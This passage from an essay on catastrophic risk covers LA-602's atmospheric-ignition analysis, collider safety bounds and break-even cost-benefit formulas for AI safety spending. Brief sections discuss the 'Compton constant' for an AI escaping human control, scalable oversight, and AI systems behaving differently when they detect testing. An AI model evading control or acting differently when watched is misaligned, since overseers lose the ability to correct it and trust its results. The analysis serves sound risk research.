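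Teller then worked through the problem in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They wrote up the result in 1946, a year after the test, in report LA-602, which stayed classified until 1973. For each temperature, they compared how fast fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

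The safety factor in LA-602 is the ratio of energy losses to gains, so the reaction dies out if it is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that they react about as often as their size allows. Losses still exceeded gains, but the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to "only about 1.6" in a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Reaching such temperatures would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, another process would then drain even more energy from the air.

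A safety factor of 1.6 means that, on very pessimistic assumptions, the air would lose 60% more energy than it gained. To convert this into a probability, the three physicists would have had to estimate how likely it was that even those assumptions understated the danger by more than 60%, and they did not try. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they also mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe was more reassuring after the war when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it was "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea.

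### Compton's three in a million

The famous figure of three in a million first appeared in 1959, in an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly*. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent describes the interview in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Compton reportedly told Buck that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

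The estimate has no visible basis. Kent points out that LA-602 contains nothing that could be used to derive a probability. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". The number also varies between accounts, and the highest version is 90 times the lowest. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), co-written by Max Tegmark, a physicist who now works on AI, gives it as three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

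The limit is easier to believe. Kent reasons that Compton would surely have corrected Buck if she had misquoted him on gambling with the future of humanity, and Kent knows of no correction. He infers that Compton really did consider a risk of about three in a million borderline acceptable for the sake of the Allied war effort. But Compton was speaking fourteen years after the test, so this is weak evidence that anyone applied such a limit in 1945.

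If Compton did hold that view, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, since some 2.3 billion people were alive at the time. Each person's risk would have been about one-thirtieth of HSE's annual tolerability limit and three times what HSE calls broadly acceptable. Hubinger's estimate for AI, more than 10% within ten years, is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### How the Moon limits the risk from a collider

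In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and it might keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

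Brookhaven's reviewers thought theory made this extremely unlikely, but they also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years, and some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. Let p be the chance that one such collision produces a dangerous strangelet that survives long enough to come to rest, and let N be the number of comparable collisions on the Moon so far. The expected number of these strangelets is Np. The Moon still exists, so Np is probably not much more than 1, which means p is at most about 1/N. The chance that a collider producing n collisions causes a disaster is therefore at most about n/N.

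Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, expected 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over the collider's ten-year life. They calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had hit iron on the Moon 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. They divided this by a million, because most strangelets made on the Moon would be moving so fast that they would break up before stopping. That leaves N = 10²², and the bound is:

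2 × 10¹¹ / 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion over ten years.

This bound depends on which collisions count as comparable. If strangelets form only at RHIC's higher energy, there have been far fewer relevant collisions on the Moon, and the bound weakens to 1 in 100,000. If they form only when one of the nuclei is as heavy as gold, the bound is 1 in 500,000. If they need both, N is no larger than n, and the bound is 1, which places no limit on the risk.

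The Moon could also have survived by luck. Kent notes that if Np were exactly 1, the Moon would still have had an e⁻¹, or 37%, chance of surviving. Mantel and Bryan's standard rules out a level of risk only if the observed result would have had less than a 1% chance at that level, so by their standard each of these bounds should be 4.6 times as high.

### Evidence from stars

Another weakness of the Moon argument is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever the collision produces flies onward at high speed. In a collider two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, which would make it much more likely to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore used head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars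 and eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare. This gave an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 500 million per year of running RHIC, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. If strangelets consume stars very slowly, the ten-year bound is 1 in 500,000.

Dar and colleagues said their result showed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but a risk at their bound would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not over that period. By the same method, they calculated that the margin of safety was about 53,000 times smaller for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was then building. That implies a bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised improving the argument.

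Even the RHIC bound fails if a strangelet can last long enough to start growing on Earth but decays in space before a star forms. Jaffe and colleagues considered this scenario contrived, but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit and said they ultimately relied on theory.

Some disasters would leave nobody to observe them. If empty space is unstable, a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of RHIC doing this at less than 2 × 10⁻³⁶, since cosmic rays had already produced about 10⁴⁷ similar collisions without any such effect. But Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that people can only find themselves in a place that no bubble has reached, however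 common bubbles are.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before a bubble could sweep through the region. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that natural disasters of this kind happen at most once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, they put the upper bound for colliders at 10⁻¹² a year and called it "reassuringly small".

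Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that most disasters can't destroy a planet before it forms, so the date of the Earth's formation can't be used to infer how common they are. This seems right for strangelets and asteroids. It is less convincing for bubbles, for which Tegmark and Bostrom mainly needed the argument, because a bubble would permanently destroy a region and prevent any more planets from forming there. Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of a thousand comes from the Brookhaven review and could be as low as ten on the review's more cautious assumptions.

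CERN commissioned its own reviews. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. The main remaining worry was that the LHC might make tiny black holes that failed to evaporate as theory predicts. As with strangelets, any black holes made by cosmic rays would be fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while the collider might produce slow ones that stayed.

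Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this worry by considering two cases. If such black holes grow slowly enough, the Earth would be safe for as long as the Sun lasts. If they grow faster, the ones that cosmic rays would have created in white dwarfs and neutron stars would have destroyed those stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. But astronomers know of such stars that have lasted a billion years or more. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They concluded that there was no significant risk, and Ellis and colleagues that there was "no conceivable danger". Neither group stated its conclusion as a probability.

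### What the bounds mean in expected deaths

Kent objected to how physicists used their bounds to reassure the public. He multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The table shows the same calculation for the other bounds.

| Argument | Highest risk it allows | Period | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, lower energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Ten years | 0.12 |
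| Moon, RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ | Ten years | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, main case (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Ten years | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Ten years | 12,000 |
| Age of the Earth (Tegmark and Bostrom) | 10⁻¹² | One year | 0.006 |

Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. On the usual assumption that a gamble with many lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the average number, a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone, which averages 120 deaths, is no better. Yet physicists had presented that bound as sufficient reassurance by itself. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and declined to say what risk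 would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the American government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version.

Álvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the subject, replied that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". A bound is only an upper limit, and all these arguments are compatible with a risk of zero. Kent agrees, and adds that the risk is zero if current theory is correct. But he argues that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to proceed even if the risk were as high as the bound. This is a good objection to the public case for RHIC, but it doesn't show that RHIC was too dangerous, because Jaffe's group also had theoretical arguments, which Kent did not assess.

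The safety argument itself may also contain a mistake. RHIC's safety report, for example, overlooked survivorship bias, and Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg calculate in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in just one step would exceed the upper limit on risk derived from supernovae.

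Kent based his own limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the acceptable risk should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He suggests a limit of 10⁻²² if the lives of future generations count equally. Even 10⁻¹⁵ is ten million times stricter than Russell's 1 in 100 million. Like the extended HSE line, Kent's limits have the weakness of starting from a rule for a single facility.

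Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which, like Russell's testimony, caps an artificial risk at the natural risk from asteroids, here about 1 in a billion a year. The main supernova bound narrowly fails this test, and Tegmark and Bostrom's bound passes easily. Kent rejects the test because people don't normally accept one risk as an excuse for imposing another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more die of natural causes. A better defence of the colliders would be that their scientific benefits justify some risk. Kent accepts that such a case is possible, but says nobody had made it.

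Kent's most practical complaint is that nobody agreed beforehand on an acceptable level of risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that John Ellis, the lead author of the 2008 review, called the LHC safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation. He may only have meant that the physics was already settled, but an experiment cannot fail a review whose conclusion is foregone. CERN also relied on its own staff. According to the legal scholar Eric Johnson in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), all five members of the 2008 group came from its Theory Division. Kent recommends including people with no stake in the experiment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also recommends appointing a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the safety case.

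### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark and his co-authors want a similar calculation for AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. They study how people and weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Once researchers can test this supervision in realistic settings, they propose estimating the constant from the measured chance that it fails. An AI company could then calculate the figure before building a more capable system.

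The constant describes a single attempt at control, so the total risk also depends on how many attempts people make. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all succeed is 90% for ten attempts and 37% for a hundred. The constant also leaves out disasters people cause by misusing an AI system they control. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that calculated it would still have to decide, as Compton reportedly did, what probability would be high enough to make the company stop.

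Physicists could study natural collisions in place of experiments, but AI developers have no natural record of advanced AI systems to check. Tegmark and Bostrom list a hostile race of space-colonising robots among the natural dangers that their bound covers, but they say the bound does not apply to disasters that only become possible once people develop a new technology. Showing to Mantel and Bryan's standard that the constant is below three in a million would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure, if developers relied on tests alone. Those trials would also have to resemble the real situation closely and account for the possibility that a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

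AI developers also lack a theory as well tested as the physics behind LA-602. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate the fusion rate and still show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Nobody can yet set a similar upper limit on what an advanced AI system might do. The supervision methods that Tegmark's group studies are also immature. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. No one has demonstrated a full argument that safeguards designed to contain an untrustworthy AI system are enough to make a powerful one safe to deploy.

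De Rújula's objection is much weaker for AI. The physicists calculated upper limits on a risk they thought was negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% is estimating the risk itself, so the expected deaths calculated from that figure are also an estimate, not an upper limit.

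## Calculating the break-even probability, with and without future generations

Expected deaths measure how large a risk is, but not whether a particular precaution against it is worth paying for. One can judge that by calculating the break-even probability, which is the probability of catastrophe at which the precaution's expected benefit equals its cost.

Let p be the probability that a catastrophe kills everyone during the period a measure covers, if nobody adopts the measure. Let e be the measure's effectiveness, the share of that probability it removes, and let V be the value of a statistical life. The measure lowers each person's chance of dying by e × p, which is worth e × p × V to them. If it costs C per person, it breaks even when e × p × V = C. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

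p* = C / (e × V)

Suppose the United States spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety every year for 20 years. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at over $310 billion a year, which is about $900 for each of 340 million Americans, or $18,000 over the 20 years. If a life is worth $10 million and the spending removes 20% of the risk:

p* = 18,000 / (0.2 × 10,000,000) = 0.9%

If the protection ends when the spending does, this 0.9% is the chance of extinction within 20 years. At a constant annual risk, that is equivalent to about 3.3% by 2100. The AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, 3%, is slightly below this, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is well above the threshold. If the research gave lasting protection, the risk after those 20 years would count too, so a lower estimate would be enough to justify the spending.

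Doubling the cost doubles p*, as does halving either the effectiveness or the value of a life. The calculation leaves out discounting, deaths in other countries and any benefits of AI that the measure delays.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reversed the question and asked how much spending a given probability of catastrophe justifies. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that comparable spending on it could be worthwhile.

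He concedes that the analogy is limited and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier study by Jones and two colleagues found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. Another problem with the comparison is that the 0.3% is the risk of death from Covid that remained despite the lost output, so it doesn't show how much risk giving up that output removed.

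Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life directly. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. This is the value of removing the whole risk, and a measure that removes only part of it is worth proportionally less.

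Jones then built a model to calculate the best amount to spend. It takes the development of AI as given, whereas his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asked whether to continue it. A representative American divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The catastrophe either happens at the end of a ten-year period or never happens. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable risk, and spending another year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. People discount the future by 1% a year and give no weight to future generations. They keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the safety it would buy.

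| Scenario | Best share of GDP to spend each year, according to the model |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Some weight for future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1%, or making the spending five times less effective than in the baseline, is enough to make the best level zero.

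These shares, from the March 2025 version of the paper, look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the baseline case, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of its cost. The equations appear to compare one year's lost consumption with the safety bought by ten years of spending. If they counted all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The 8.1% average has the same problem.

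The $100,000 figure is unaffected, but it supports large spending only if the money removes enough of the risk. If the risk is 1%, spending 1% of GDP for 20 years must remove 18% of it to be worthwhile. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, the spending would remove only about 6.5%, which raises the break-even probability, p*, to 2.8%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in those 20 years at 5% could still support the spending, but someone who accepts Jones's 1% would need to think the money works better than Jones assumes.

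### A case based on Americans now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply US agencies' cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

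They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of a population of under 9 billion, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
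2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it by 7% a year, leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

If the package always removes the same proportion of the risk, it breaks even for living Americans at a 1.4% chance of catastrophe per decade, not far below the 1.85% the calculation assumes. But Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. If they use that estimate, value each life at $11.8 million and apply a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

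Most of the money in the package would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. On the cautious assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. Spending $10 billion on AI safety is therefore much easier to justify than funding the whole package.

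### Why they leave out the distant future

Longtermists are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Their best-known argument for preventing extinction is that an enormous number of people could live good lives in the future, and that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if they never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut Social Security and medical care, or maintain sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist, so no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

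They also think the longtermist policy would add little safety, because the best measures against AI and pandemics already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures often overlap with them. In their example, safer research halves the chance of an engineered pathogen spreading, and wastewater monitoring halves the chance that its spread leads to an existential catastrophe. If the combined risk is 1%, either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

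Ord objected that longtermists need not make such demands. Someone can care equally about people in all periods and still believe there are limits to what a government may force the living to sacrifice, just as someone can care equally about foreigners without thinking the state should spend everything on them. He added that extinction can be especially bad for reasons unrelated to the number of future people, such as a duty not to break a chain of generations stretching back thousands of years. He suggested a long-term target of spending 1% of world output on existential risks, which he thought was close to what Shulman and Thornley proposed.

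They replied that they had meant only the argument from the number of future people. Other longtermist arguments may avoid its extreme conclusions, but a government can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to deserve funding. They also noted that their $400 billion covers a decade, so the yearly amount is well below Ord's 1%.

Ord seems right that a longtermist can consistently accept limits on sacrifice. Such a limit caps C but doesn't provide a value for the break-even probability, p*. To calculate p*, a government has to decide how much weight to give future people.

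Shulman and Thornley suggest counting what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans would pay $5 a year each, that would fund $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which a few survivors could outlast a catastrophe. Over the 20-year safety programme, the same $5 a year would add up to only $100 per person, against a cost of $18,000. People might offer more if they thought about the question. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

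### Adding future people to the formula

Let F be the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent, divided by the number of people alive now. The formula becomes:

p* = C / (e × (V + F))

In the last scenario in the table above, Jones assumed one future person for each living person. He valued a future person's whole life twice as highly as the remaining life of today's average American, who is about 40. F is therefore twice V, which lowers the p* of the 20-year programme from 0.9% to 0.3%.

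Suppose instead that many future generations follow, each as large as the present one and each counting for a fraction d of the one before. The total value, including people now alive, is V × (1 + d + d² + …), which equals V / (1 − d) when d is less than 1.

| Weight of each generation compared with the one before | Total weight, counting the living as 1 | p* for the 20-year programme |
|---|---|---|
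| 0% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.45% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.009% |
| 100%, for a thousand generations | 1,000 | 0.0009% |
| 100%, without end | Unlimited | Approaches zero |

Without discounting, every extra generation adds the same amount to the total, so the total has no upper limit and p* can fall below any positive probability. A long enough future would therefore justify any measure, however expensive it is and however little risk it removes. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could accept this conclusion.

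Ordinary government discounting nearly removes the effect of counting future generations. At 3% a year, a generation born 30 years later counts 41% as much as the one before it, which lowers the break-even probability p* only to 0.53%. At 7% a year, p* is 0.78%. But agencies use these rates because money can earn a return elsewhere and because people are impatient, and neither reason shows that a life in 2100 matters less than a life today.

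### When later dangers shorten the future

The weights in the table can reflect extinction risk instead of discounting. If each generation has a 10% chance of being the last, humanity reaches the next generation with probability 0.9, the one after with probability 0.81, and so on. The expected total is ten generations, including this one, so p* can't fall below 0.09% even for someone who values all generations equally.

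The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point against the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. People who think the risk is high often expect it to stay high, which leaves much less future to save. Suppose a measure removes a fifth of this generation's risk. If the risk is 10% in every generation, the measure removes two percentage points and the expected future is ten generations, so the gain is 0.2 generations. If the risk is 1% in every generation, the measure removes 0.2 points and the expected future is a hundred generations, so the gain is again 0.2 generations. The higher risk estimate therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the measure.

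If a life is worth $10 million, a gain of a fifth of a generation is still worth $2 million per living person, more than a hundred times the per-person cost of the 20-year programme. Thorstad's argument therefore undermines the case for unlimited spending but not the case for that programme.

A longtermist can avoid this result by arguing that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% for this generation and 0.1% for every later one, humanity can expect to last about a thousand more generations if it survives this one. The same measure cuts the current risk by two percentage points, so it adds an expected 20 generations. AI risk might follow this pattern if people either lose control of the first very powerful systems or learn to control them for good. But the large gain depends on the risk falling a hundredfold and staying low for tens of thousands of years, and there is very little evidence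 that it will.

Danger may also make people less willing to invest. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the yearly chance that one person dies, m, from the yearly chance that humanity ends, M. A selfish person weights a benefit t years away by (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can ignore m if births replace deaths, but not M, because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. Their weight is therefore (1 − M)^t. If their estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

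This seems too strong as a claim about safety measures. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for an intervention that people believe will lower the risk, because that belief also makes them more patient. The break-even formula applies to these interventions, and a higher p always increases the benefit it calculates. Their argument is stronger against slow projects, such as training researchers whose work might pay off in 30 years, since humanity may not last long enough to use the results.

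### How far the value of a statistical life can stretch

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by observing how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. The risks are small, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. If people would pay $1,000 on average to avoid a risk of that size, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 runs from $7 million, which would give the 20-year programme a p* of 1.3%, to $16.5 million, which would give it a p* of 0.55%.

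Applying the same rate to much larger risks eventually gives amounts that people could not pay. By the formula, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction from 50% to 10% would be worth $4 million per person, but an average American produces only about $3.4 million in 40 years at today's GDP per person. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more. The formula is least reliable for measures that cost each person a large part of their income. The 20-year programme is much less affected. At its break-even point, it removes 20% of a 0.9% risk, or 0.18 percentage points, though this is still 18 times the size of a typical risk in the studies.

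The formula also treats extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a response to Jones's paper, questions this assumption. It also mentions catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as an extreme concentration of political power. Neither the formula nor a yearly risk of death accounts for these.

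Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests the assumption against US spending on asteroid deflection. She roughly estimates that spending about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. With the lower figure, the p* of the 20-year programme would be 12%.

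But people who buy safety cheaply may value it at more than they paid. Someone who pays $20 for a smoke alarm might have paid $500. The asteroid figure would show how much Americans value their lives only if they had turned down further protection at a similar price. Chevalier addresses this by assuming that more spending would have bought safety at the same rate, but acknowledges that it may not have. She also suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may hope to benefit from each other's spending.

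The last explanation also matters for AI. An American programme would protect people everywhere, but the formula counts only the benefit to the Americans who pay for it. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost.

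### Guessing the effectiveness

The value of a statistical life is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The effectiveness of spending on AI safety is uncertain by far more, and p* depends on it just as strongly. p* is 0.36% if the 20-year programme removes half of the risk, but 18% if it removes only 1% of it.

The two main studies make reasonable-looking but very different guesses about how much risk spending would remove. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove about 5% of the risk they consider. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the same amount would remove less than 0.5% of the risk from AI. The packages differ, since most of Shulman and Thornley's money goes to pandemics, but neither figure is based on measurements of what safety spending has achieved. Jones picked a wide range of values and put his baseline near the middle. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge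 number of worlds consistent with what we know, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This illustrates what a 0.1-percentage-point reduction means, but isn't independent evidence that the package would achieve one.

Lashkari also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from decisions about AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how people develop AI. How well these proposals work depends partly on how developers elsewhere respond. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains its developers, other countries may take more risks to gain an advantage. If such reactions cut the effectiveness of an $18,000 measure below 0.18%, p* would exceed 100%, and the measure would not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain without it.

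## Matching the required probability to the cost of the measure

The break-even probability of a long halt can be hundreds of times higher than that of a research programme. The table applies the formula p* = C / (e × V) to six possible American measures, assuming a population of 340 million and a value of $10 million per life. Most of the cost and effectiveness figures are round assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

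| Measure | Cost per person | Assumed effectiveness | p* | p* if a tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, $1 billion a year for ten years | $29 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Mandatory audits, $5 billion a year for ten years | $147 | 2% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| A required share of computing power for safety | $510 | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| A broad programme, 1% of GDP for ten years | $9,000 | 20% | 0.45% | 4.5% |
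| A delay of six months | $18,500 | 10% | 1.9% | 19% |
| A halt of ten years | $370,000 | 50% | 7.4% | 74% |

If the protection lasts until 2100, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should support the three cheapest measures. Someone who accepts the AI experts' estimate of 3% should also support the broad programme and the six-month delay, and someone whose estimate is 10% should support all six measures. If every measure were a tenth as effective, the person with the 10% estimate would no longer support the delay or the halt, and the person with the 0.38% estimate would fund only the research.

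Dividing a measure's effectiveness by ten therefore changes the decision as much as dividing the probability of catastrophe by ten. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects a measure to remove 1% of that risk should pay the same for it as someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and expects the measure to remove 10% of it.

### Computing power for safety

The figures for computing power adapt a model from the economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. It uses 50% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator then moves some of the share for customers to safety research, mostly early on, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

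In Gan's scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The chance of permanently losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, so the measure is 32% or 44% effective. If Americans valued the services at $1 trillion a year, the loss would come to about $510 per person, and at 32% effectiveness p* would be 0.016%, the lowest in the table. The table uses 5% effectiveness instead, because Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates, and because losing control of AI need not kill everyone.

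The company could also take the computing power from its work on capabilities. That slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. In the baseline case, also allowing these cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Cutting capabilities work becomes more attractive as customers give up more computing power, because each additional unit is a greater loss to them than the last.

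### Why the next dollar matters

A measure can be worth its total cost even when the last part of the spending is not worthwhile. Suppose the first $1 billion a year of safety research removes 1% of the risk, and each further billion removes half as much as the one before. A programme of $4 billion a year costs $118 per person over ten years and removes 1.9% of the risk, so it breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.06%. Someone who puts that probability at 0.1% might conclude that the whole programme is worth funding.

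But the third billion on its own is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 0.12%, and the fourth only if it is at least 0.24%. At a risk of 0.1%, the full programme is worth $70 per person more than it costs, while a programme of $2 billion a year is worth $91 more, so the person should stop at $2 billion. To decide how much to do, we have to compare the cost of each further step with the risk it removes, given what companies and governments are already doing.

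Conversely, an additional test could be well worth running even if the audit system looks like poor value on average. The system may have been expensive to set up, but another test could be cheap once the inspectors are in place.

### What a delay costs

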